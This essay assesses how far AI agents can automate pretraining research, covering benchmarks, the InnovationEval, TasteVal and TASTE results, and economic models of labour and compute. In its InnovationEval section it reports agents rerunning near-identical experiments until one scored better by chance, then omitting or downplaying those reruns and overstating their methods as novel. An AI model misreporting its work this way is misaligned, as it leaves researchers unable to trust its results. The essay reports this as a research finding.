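The loss sometimes jumps during the run. MAI-Base-1 had several such spikes early on, which Microsoft AI traced mainly to computer code in the training text and to steps in which too many tokens went to the same few experts. The loss recovered each time without the company skipping any text or changing any settings.

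An agent is well suited to this kind of diagnosis. It can look up the text in the affected batches, find the layers where the numbers grew, and compare the event with earlier spikes. Deciding how to respond is harder. If the last good copy of the model is half an hour old, rolling back at once loses half an hour of training, while waiting six hours for a recovery that never comes loses six and a half. On time alone, waiting makes sense only if the chance of recovery is above 92%. But rolling back may not help, because Microsoft AI's software repeats a run bit for bit, and the same spike would return unless the team also skipped some text or changed a setting.

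Hardware faults are more frequent but mostly routine. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 log to hardware. People had to do significant manual work only three times in 54 days, because ordinary software handled the rest. At Microsoft AI, spare machines take over from broken ones, and a separate process saves copies of the model while training continues. After a restart, the software repeats some steps and compares the losses with the original losses, which can expose a machine that calculates wrongly without crashing.

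The notes in *mai 1* give MAI-Base-1's goodput, the share of time spent on useful training, as 90.0%. An agent that repaired every fault instantly could therefore have shortened that run by at most a tenth. Agents are most useful for the rare faults that the standard software doesn't recognise.

The decision with the most compute at stake is whether to stop a run that is going badly. Under the invented baseline curve above, finishing 0.5% above the forecast loss would be equivalent to wasting about 40% of the compute, but the forecast could easily be wrong by that much. The loss partway through is also a poor guide to the final loss, since Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimisers change as the learning rate came down near the end of training.

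Suppose the example's run looks slightly worse than forecast after ten days. The team has already spent $5.4 million on it. Finishing would cost another $6.7 million, while starting again would cost $12.1 million and take three more weeks, plus the time to find the fault. An agent can keep these figures up to date and search the logs for a bug that would explain the shortfall. If it finds none, someone with authority over the budget has to decide whether the run is faulty or the forecast was wrong.

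## Giving agents a whole research project

Agents can do most steps of a pretraining project when someone else sets the task and defines success. An agent given the whole project has to do every step competently, even if it only builds a model with known methods. To improve on those methods, it also has to come up with its own idea and judge whether the idea is any good.

### Carrying out a complete run

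*PreTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark released in December, has an agent pretrain a language model within 24 hours on 16 H100s, with open internet access. It then scores the model on 22 few-shot tests, in which each question follows a few solved examples. The model that Gemini 4 Neon trained averaged 35.6, and the one that GPT-6.2 Astra trained averaged 34.7. Both trained models scored higher than some reference models built by people and lower than others.

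The compute budget is small. Sixteen GPUs running for 24 hours provide 384 GPU-hours, which cost about $1,050 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. That is only a third more GPU time than Hugging Face's standard proxy run. At 40% utilisation, it provides about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/11,500 of the compute in the 70-billion-parameter example. At 20 tokens per parameter, the whole budget would train a model of about 2.1 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens, and any time the agent spends comparing recipes leaves less for the final run.

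The benchmark therefore covers the whole process, but at a size where the hardest decisions don't come up. The agent can't lose more than about a thousand dollars of compute, and it has no room for a scaling ladder. Hardware faults are also unlikely, since at Meta's rate 16 GPUs would be interrupted about once every four months.

The reference models don't show how the agents compare with human researchers, because the training budgets were unequal. A model trained with ten times the compute can score higher even if its recipe is worse. The 0.9-point gap between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra is also hard to interpret, because changing only the random seed moved a 12-benchmark average by up to half a point in Niklaus and colleagues' data experiments.

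A stronger objection is that the agents may simply have found good recipes online. Hugging Face's guide, the nanochat code, the Muon optimiser and datasets such as ClimbMix are all public, and combining them competently should produce a decent small model. That still takes skill, and in 2025 agents struggled to reproduce even single speedrun records. But the scores don't show whether an agent could improve on the recipes it found.

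*PreTrainBench* also reports that bits per byte, a measure of loss, predicted the benchmark scores poorly. This is a problem for an agent with one day, because loss is its quickest signal for choosing between recipes. Benchmark scores from small models are noisier, and relying on them gives the agent more incentive to fit the data to the tests.

The start-up Mirendil has reported a far larger project. According to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), one researcher and a set of agents built Mirendil-Base, a model for code with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, in three and a half months. The agents' tokens, data processing and research experiments cost under $10 million in total. They started without an existing training framework and used only public data. Agents wrote over 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the errors. The researcher decided what to try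 and which results to trust, and intervened when necessary.

Mirendil measured how well the model predicts code from repositories outside its training data. The model's loss was 0.222, against 0.193 for Kimi K3. 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, reports that the test used seven repositories and that Mirendil-Base beat several other large open models. The comparison favours a model that specialises in code, and a low loss on code doesn't guarantee that the model can complete software tasks. This was also a single project, so nobody knows how much the result depended on the researcher's skill.

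Even so, Mirendil-Base is much better evidence than *PreTrainBench* that agents can do the engineering of a large run. But it doesn't show whether they could have made the researcher's decisions. Mirendil concludes that the bottleneck is moving from expert labour to compute, data and the researcher's judgement.

### Finding a method that nobody has supplied

Testing whether an agent can invent a method requires a problem with a known good answer that the agent has never seen. Epoch AI built such a test, InnovationEval, around one recent paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO is a post-training method, so the results are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

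Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the test. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. That is nearly eight times the budget of *PreTrainBench*. Each agent had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing baseline, and Epoch AI compared the improvement with SDPO's. When newer models came out that had probably seen the paper in training, Epoch AI tested them too:

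| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjusting for training time |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but still below the paper's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments |
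| Claude Fable 5 | Given the paper's text | Below the paper's score |

GPT-5.6 Sol's figure fell from 35% to 15% because its method made training much slower. Even the 15% seems to have come from the model's knowledge of earlier methods rather than from a new idea.

None of the agents that had the SDPO paper matched the result, so carrying out an unfamiliar method was a bottleneck as well as coming up with ideas. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that works, much as weaker models gave up on good optimisers in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments.

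The agents' reports were also misleading. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted its own reruns from its report. Both agents presented their mechanisms as novel and effective, but the mechanisms were neither. A researcher who delegates a project like this has to check every result, which uses up much of the time saved.

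InnovationEval has a small sample of one paper and, in the main test, two models. Fable 5 may also be an unfair choice because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Instead of using a fixed score, they had the researchers who wrote the papers grade the agents' work as if reviewing for a top conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. Neither paper was about pretraining. One was about how language models adopt and change personas, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

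Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens, money for GPUs and full web access. The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Yet the personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

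The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The problem was that the agents began with their most ambitious ideas and dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and then argued that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

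The agents also handled criticism badly. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human graders. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, although both had used less than half of their token budget. Kirgis and colleagues warn against concluding that AI can already judge research better than it can do it, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them.

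They found no sign that these agents had hidden or misrepresented results, in contrast with InnovationEval. This may be because the shadow evaluations had no score to raise, so repeating a run until it gave a lucky result would have helped the agent little.

The evidence comes from only five runs, two of which were pilots with the model's reasoning switched off. One of the others repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. It made many of the same mistakes, but spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days instead of leaving most of it unused. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check its interpretation.

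Broader tests show similar results but give less insight into the causes. MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 fields, and agents must find a better machine learning method, not just get a higher score. 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026) describes the results as far from optimistic. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports on a November 2026 benchmark of 25 research challenges, in which agents had 12 hours on H100s and needed to devise their own experiments and measures. All five models fell below the target.

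### What research judgement consists of

Research judgement, which many researchers call taste, means deciding which questions to pursue, which results to believe and when to commit a large budget. Tests of these separate skills give very different results.

Agents do best at designing experiments on a problem that someone has already chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included choosing pretraining data and pretraining language models. Each attempt had 40 hours of computation on one H100, about a tenth of the *PreTrainBench* budget. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

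Their measure is the experimental compute that the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute that the model needed. They call this ratio a compute multiplier, although it compares researchers rather than training methods. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, and its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best expert, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

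Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, and this growth is not accelerating. The models are improving quickly at matching an expert's result with less compute, but more slowly at beating it. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, so an agent that picks a poor experiment finds out within hours and can try another. The agents in the shadow evaluations could not do this so easily.

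Choosing a direction before the results are in is harder. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices between paths in long tasks. In research tasks, they picked the better path about 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two paths. In engineering tasks, they averaged 58% on one type of question and 36% on another, so the difficulty isn't limited to research.

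The main test for judging whole proposals is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which covers AI safety research instead of pretraining. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them. The researchers often disagreed, with agreement estimated at 53% before discussion. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68% on the judgements they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs.

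Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, the score for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models besides Astra scored near chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so TASTE can't rank the models. The scores are still some evidence that the models agree with experienced researchers less than the researchers agree with one another.

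GPT-6.2 Astra came a close second on *PreTrainBench*. Completing a small pretraining run and judging research proposals therefore seem to be fairly separate abilities, at least as these benchmarks measure them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks that in everyday use the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

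A deeper weakness of TASTE is that nobody carried out the proposals. It measures agreement with researchers' preferences, which could be wrong. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answer the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly each answers it. A better prompt might correct that.

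In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote over 90,000 proposals in four research areas, which the benchmark compared with papers from 2026. The models covered the tasks and methods that researchers took up, but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. This mismatch alone doesn't prove poor judgement, because a model could have a good idea that people missed. Experts therefore reviewed proposals without knowing which came from a model. They rated the AI proposals lower than the real papers, especially on the chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that didn't resemble any human paper.

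The *IdeaTaste* results fit the shadow evaluations, where the agents' opening ideas impressed the graders but the work that followed did not. They suggest that the models can name a promising direction but have more trouble turning it into an experiment that would settle the question, and changing course when the first version fails. None of these benchmarks tests the decision to commit a large budget, and repeating that decision often enough to score it would be very expensive.

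### Better ideas or more attempts

Researchers expected this division of labour before capable agents existed. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and mentioned reasoning, novelty and reliability as obstacles. Most also predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once AI could solve the engineering benchmarks of the time, so they did not think the speedup depended on AI having good ideas.

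*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) makes a similar argument with two more years of evidence. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at engineering for large GPU clusters within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run and good ideas more valuable relative to good software. He doubts that this will make the models themselves very different. But he thinks it reasonable to predict that research on pretraining architecture and data will be automated in two to three years, at least for the current type of model. His predictions imply that much of pretraining research is closer to engineering than to invention.

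The opposing view is that taste mainly saves experiments. A researcher with good taste tries ten ideas to find one that works. If agents can try a hundred for the same money, they don't need taste. Anthropic gave this view some support when it had Claude agents train models on their own to improve the models' scores on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Those failures were measurable, so the agents could learn from the scores which ideas worked.

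How far attempts can replace judgement depends on what a test costs and how often it is wrong. Let p be the share of ideas that really help, and f the chance that a useless idea passes the test. If every helpful idea passes, the share of passing ideas that are real improvements is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

With a threshold of two standard deviations above the baseline, f is about 2.3%. The table compares good judgement, where one idea in ten helps, with poor judgement, where one in a hundred does. The costs are for the number of tests needed, on average, to find one helpful idea at $2.74 per GPU-hour:

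| | 1 idea in 10 helps | 1 idea in 100 helps |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tests on one GPU | $2 | $23 |
| Tests at 0.1% of the 70-billion-parameter run | $121,000 | $1.2 million |
| Tests at 1% of that run | $1.2 million | $12.1 million |
| Passing ideas that are real | 83% | 31% |

Poor judgement wastes almost no compute when each test takes five minutes, and an agent can make up for it by working through the night. But when each test uses 1% of the compute of the full-scale run, poor judgement wastes as much compute as the run itself. An agent with poor judgement also reports more false discoveries, which take further runs to weed out. More attempts can therefore make up for poor judgement in kernel work and small speedruns, but much less easily for ideas that show their value only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest that such ideas, above all the transformer, account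 for most past progress.

There is also evidence that running many small experiments isn't enough. Prime Intellect compared the best runs of its 18 models after equal numbers of speedrun experiments instead of equal hours. The order of the models barely changed, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 still led because they got more from each experiment than the other models. The comparison doesn't show whether a weak model would have caught up if it had run a hundred times as many experiments.

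In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team behind the shadow evaluations accepts that agents can make quick progress where success is easy to verify, such as in making existing systems more efficient. The team doesn't expect work on such problems to produce broad, explosive progress, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much of frontier research requires open-ended work. The share may be fairly low for pretraining, where much of the work is judged by a loss, a benchmark average or a time per step.

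A company could test directly whether experienced researchers choose experiments better than agents do. It could collect a few hundred proposed changes to a pretraining recipe, have researchers and agents each select 20, and draw another 20 at random. It would then train models of several sizes with each selected change and count how many gains held at the largest size. If the researchers' choices succeeded much more often than the agents', their judgement would be worth paying for. If all three sets did about equally well, the money would be better spent on more attempts. The success of Wang and colleagues' predictor suggests that agents would beat the random draw, but the predictor ranked variations on existing set-ups, which were unlikely to include unusual ideas.

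The other useful test would repeat InnovationEval with several pretraining methods the models have never seen, at budgets of 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 GPU-hours. If the agents' share of the human gain kept rising with the budget, more attempts would be making up for weaker judgement. If it levelled off early, as the gains of METR's agents did on the speedrun, more compute would mostly produce further variations on the ideas the agents already had.

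## Estimating the overall speed-up when compute is limited

How much agents speed up pretraining research overall depends on how much of the work they speed up and whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain when only part of a job gets faster. It is the formula for a faster kernel turned upside down, with p now the share of the work that becomes s times faster:

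overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents make 60% of the work ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, a speed-up of about 2.2 times.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | That share goes ten times faster | That share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Suppose a researcher spends two days writing and checking a change, waits a day and a half for Hugging Face's standard proxy run, and spends half a day analyzing the results. If agents do the writing, checking and analysis ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 4 days to 1.75, and the run takes up 86% of it. Doubling the agents' speed again would save only three hours, while halving the length of the run would save 18.

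Amdahl's law assumes that the team keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions. A real team would do more of the tasks that agents had sped up. For example, it might use the extra labour for planning and so need fewer runs.

### Labour, compute and the elasticity of substitution

Economists allow for such changes with a production function:

output = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is research labour, whether from people or agents. Both equal 1 today. The weight a measures how much compute matters at the start, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more labour per unit of compute. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

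With ten times the labour, the same compute and a = 0.5, an elasticity of 0.5 means that ρ = −1, so output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 900 times | 2.0 | 30 | 240 |

With σ = 0.5, output can at most double, however much labour the company adds. At the start, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to output in all three columns. After labour has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only 0.09% if σ is 0.5, because researchers already have more good ideas than the GPUs can test. It adds 0.76% if σ is 2, because researchers can still find ways to learn more from the same GPUs.

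In the extreme case, σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so a team that already uses all its compute gains nothing from more labour.

Amdahl's law is this formula with σ = 0.5, if agents speed up all the labour and none of the computation. Forecasting with Amdahl's law therefore assumes that labour and compute are complements.

The result also depends on the weight a. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a company divides its budget well, each input's share of spending equals its weight at that allocation. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.9 billion on salaries and all other costs except serving users, which suggests a weight of roughly 0.6 for compute. With that weight, ten times the labour would give 1.6, 2.5 or 3.5 times the output for the three elasticities, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5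 would fall from 2 to 1.7.

Output here means research effort, and progress may grow more slowly than effort because researchers working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for this effect. If progress grew with the 0.7th power of effort (an invented figure), 3.2 times the effort would bring only 2.2 times the progress.

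### Opposite answers from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. How strongly the companies shifted towards compute should reveal how easily it replaces labour:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

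Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, compute per employee should rise about threefold when σ is 0.5 and a hundredfold when σ is 2.

With 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they got σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw FLOP. The number of such experiments is

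E = x × research compute / training compute

where x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. This version gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing without more large experiments.

The two versions disagree because FLOP became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, since models grew faster than the price of compute fell. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they wanted FLOP, they were spending more of their budget on an input that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. But if they wanted large experiments, the price of those had risen faster than wages, and the companies would spend a larger share on them if labour could not replace them.

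Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first has better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and it did.

The data are weak. The headcounts include operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest problem is the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The error would not matter if the true ratio were different but steady, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was steady.

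The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the original estimate is above it. The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check, but all of those checks rely on data in which the number of experiments hardly varies.

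No better estimate had appeared by September 2026, judging by the review in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or different amounts of AI labour, which would cost less. Its cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

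It would be hard to tell from that survey whether σ is low or high. With a = 0.5, doubling the labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could say which figure is closer to the truth. The elasticity makes a large difference only when labour grows many times over, and managers have little experience of that.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) takes a more direct approach, reporting interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, every copy as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, for 900 times the cognitive labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional compute.

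Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said that experiments were already queueing for compute, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. Their estimates, converted into multiples of the normal speed, were:

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
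| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.10 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.20 |

The last three columns cover only the experimental part of a project. The ranges for overall progress come mostly from estimates over different time spans. Researcher 4, for instance, expected three years of progress to take under four months, but ten years to take three or four years.

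Forethought summarises the researchers' overall estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. In the production function with a = 0.5, multiplying labour by 900 gives speed-ups in that range if σ is between about 0.5 and 0.93. Both values are below 1, so even the most optimistic researcher's estimate is consistent with labour and compute being complements. The implied elasticities would be higher if the researchers' estimates also allowed for good ideas running out.

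The researchers' answers are rough guesses and sometimes inconsistent, and their reasons are more useful than their numbers. Researcher 5, for example, gave small gains for each way of using experiments better, including 5% for setting priorities better. Together these gains give a speed-up of about 1.5 times, so most of the three- to tenfold speed-up would have to come from somewhere else. The sample was also tiny and came from the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviews took place before agents could run a training experiment unaided.

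### How labour can stretch compute

The main reply to the compute limit is that companies waste much of their research compute, and that more labour could reduce the waste.

Choosing better experiments is probably the most valuable way to speed up research when compute is limited. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, and that abundant labour would help find more of them. Another thought that near-perfect choices would not be "that much better than what competent researchers already do". The *TasteVal* results, in which a model needed less than half as much compute as the best expert, support the first view, at least for small tasks.

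Removing bugs saves whole runs. The interviewees said that the most wasteful bug may be a confused research question, where the code works but the researcher realises only afterwards that the experiment was misguided. They expected smaller savings in large experiments, because teams usually find coding errors in small experiments first.

Replacing large experiments with small ones saves compute directly and also affects Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. If a company can reliably predict a full-size result from a run with a thousandth of the frontier compute, it can do a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-size run, and x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu assume that x stays fixed, but it rises if agents become better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Labour then replaces compute even when research depends on near-frontier experiments.

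These savings multiply. Suppose agents raise the utilisation of experiments from 20% to 30%, stop poor runs early enough to fit in 1.35 times as many, and prevent bugs that used to spoil a fifth of all runs. The same GPUs then do about 2.5 times as much useful work:

1.5 × 1.35 × 1.25 ≈ 2.5

With ten times the labour and σ = 0.5, output rises to about 4 instead of 1.8. This exceeds the ceiling of 2, which applies only if labour can't change how much useful work a GPU does. Much of the disagreement about σ is really about how much more useful work labour can get out of each GPU.

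More labour might also bring forward the rare ideas that matter most. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had recognised the advantages of attention before the 2017 transformer paper. If Douglas is right, the field lacked someone to combine the existing ideas, which more labour could have provided. However, hindsight may make the transformer seem easier to invent than it was.

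### Why the savings run out

Most of these savings can happen only once. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and the savings from fixing bugs end once all the bugs are fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the result as a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while agents use up the easy gains, then slows to the pace set by whatever they can't improve.

Full-scale tests are the clearest example of work that agents can't shrink, because some changes show their true effect only in large models. One interviewee cited tuning a model to people's preferences, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. Near-frontier tests also need more compute as the largest training runs grow. If a company's research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, while the largest training runs grew fivefold, the company could run a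 third fewer near-frontier experiments each year.

Ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement as

rate of improvement in A = θ·A^φ·F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as reaching a given capability takes less training compute. F is research effort, the output of the production function, and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, parallel work is partly wasted. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

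*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This suggests that effort has to keep tripling to keep progress steady. Suppose agents permanently make research effort 3.2 times what it would otherwise be. In a simple version of the model that fits those figures (λ = 1 and φ = 0), the company makes 1.8 years' worth of progress in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 1.05 in the third. In the long run, it ends up only about one year ahead of where it would have been without agents.

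For the acceleration to last, better models have to keep making research more productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how much more, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. Under the estimates above, that rise has to make research 2.7 times as productive to sustain the acceleration, or about 15% more productive per point. The actual gain since coding agents appeared has been around 9% per point, which would make research only 1.8 times as productive after a 6.5-point rise. The 9% figure is very rough because it is based on reported gains among AI engineers, and it seems to be rising.

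Running the agents also takes processors. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. According to OpenAI figures that Patel cites, the top tenth of its researchers by agent use went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, $7,000 would rent more than 100 H100s for a full day.

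If agents that multiply labour by ten use a fifth of the research compute, the gain in output falls from 1.8 times to 1.5 times if σ is 0.5, but only from 4.3 times to 4.1 times if σ is 2. The compute that agents use therefore reduces the gain more when σ is lower, which is also when agents help less. Forethought's scenario left out this effect by giving the copies their own compute.

### Where Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill disagree

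In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed these limits with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and chief scientist of Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), they first discussed the most likely technical reason why superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036, and none of the three guests gave a shortage of compute as an opening answer.

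Schulman named weak judgement and models' inability to check their own work well enough as limits. He said a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive. This is the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, in which the part that stays slow, here judgement, limits the overall speed-up. Millidge said models might master everything people put into a benchmark and still fail to generalise beyond it, though he thought this unlikely. O'Neill asked how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best possible method. If further progress needs a new kind of method, he wasn't sure that models trained with the current one could discover it.

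They also forecast when AI researchers would become ten times as productive. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman said two years and Millidge agreed. O'Neill said five to ten years, because he thinks the bottleneck is his own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment.

Even if Schulman is right, making each researcher ten times as productive may not produce ten times the progress. In the production function with a = 0.5 and fixed compute, tenfold output takes 28 times the labour if σ is 2 and 100 times if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can achieve it.

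O'Neill is most doubtful about research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. His example is OpenAI's early decision to train models to predict text while DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. He thinks that decision came from intuition rather than from optimising a score. Schulman recalled that people at OpenAI had expected plain next-token prediction to fail, because the interesting parts of language contribute so little to the loss that noise would hide them. An agent told to improve the best methods of the time might never have tried next-token prediction.

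In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI tools to bring at least a year of rapid progress, but not a runaway acceleration. Patel became more optimistic after the discussion. In November Patel argued that AI companies care mainly about whether a recipe works, not why, so working through huge numbers of well-defined ideas should help even more in AI research than it has in mathematics. The comparison leaves out the compute needed for checking, which is small for a formal proof but large for an idea that needs a full-scale test.

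## Measuring research speed inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish data on how their own researchers use agents, so estimates of the speed-up no longer have to rely on interviews and economic models. But these figures measure very different things, and more agent activity doesn't necessarily mean faster research. An agent can run all night without finishing anything, or finish an experiment that tests a useless idea.

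| Type of measure | Examples | What a rise can show | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Agent hours, tokens | Researchers find agents worth running | Longer or more wasteful sessions |
| Activity | Code written, experiments run | Some steps have become faster | More GPUs, smaller experiments |
| Task success | Share of delegated tasks completed | Agents have become more capable | Researchers delegate easier tasks |
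| Outcome | Loss, capability scores | Models are improving faster | More compute, better data, human ideas |

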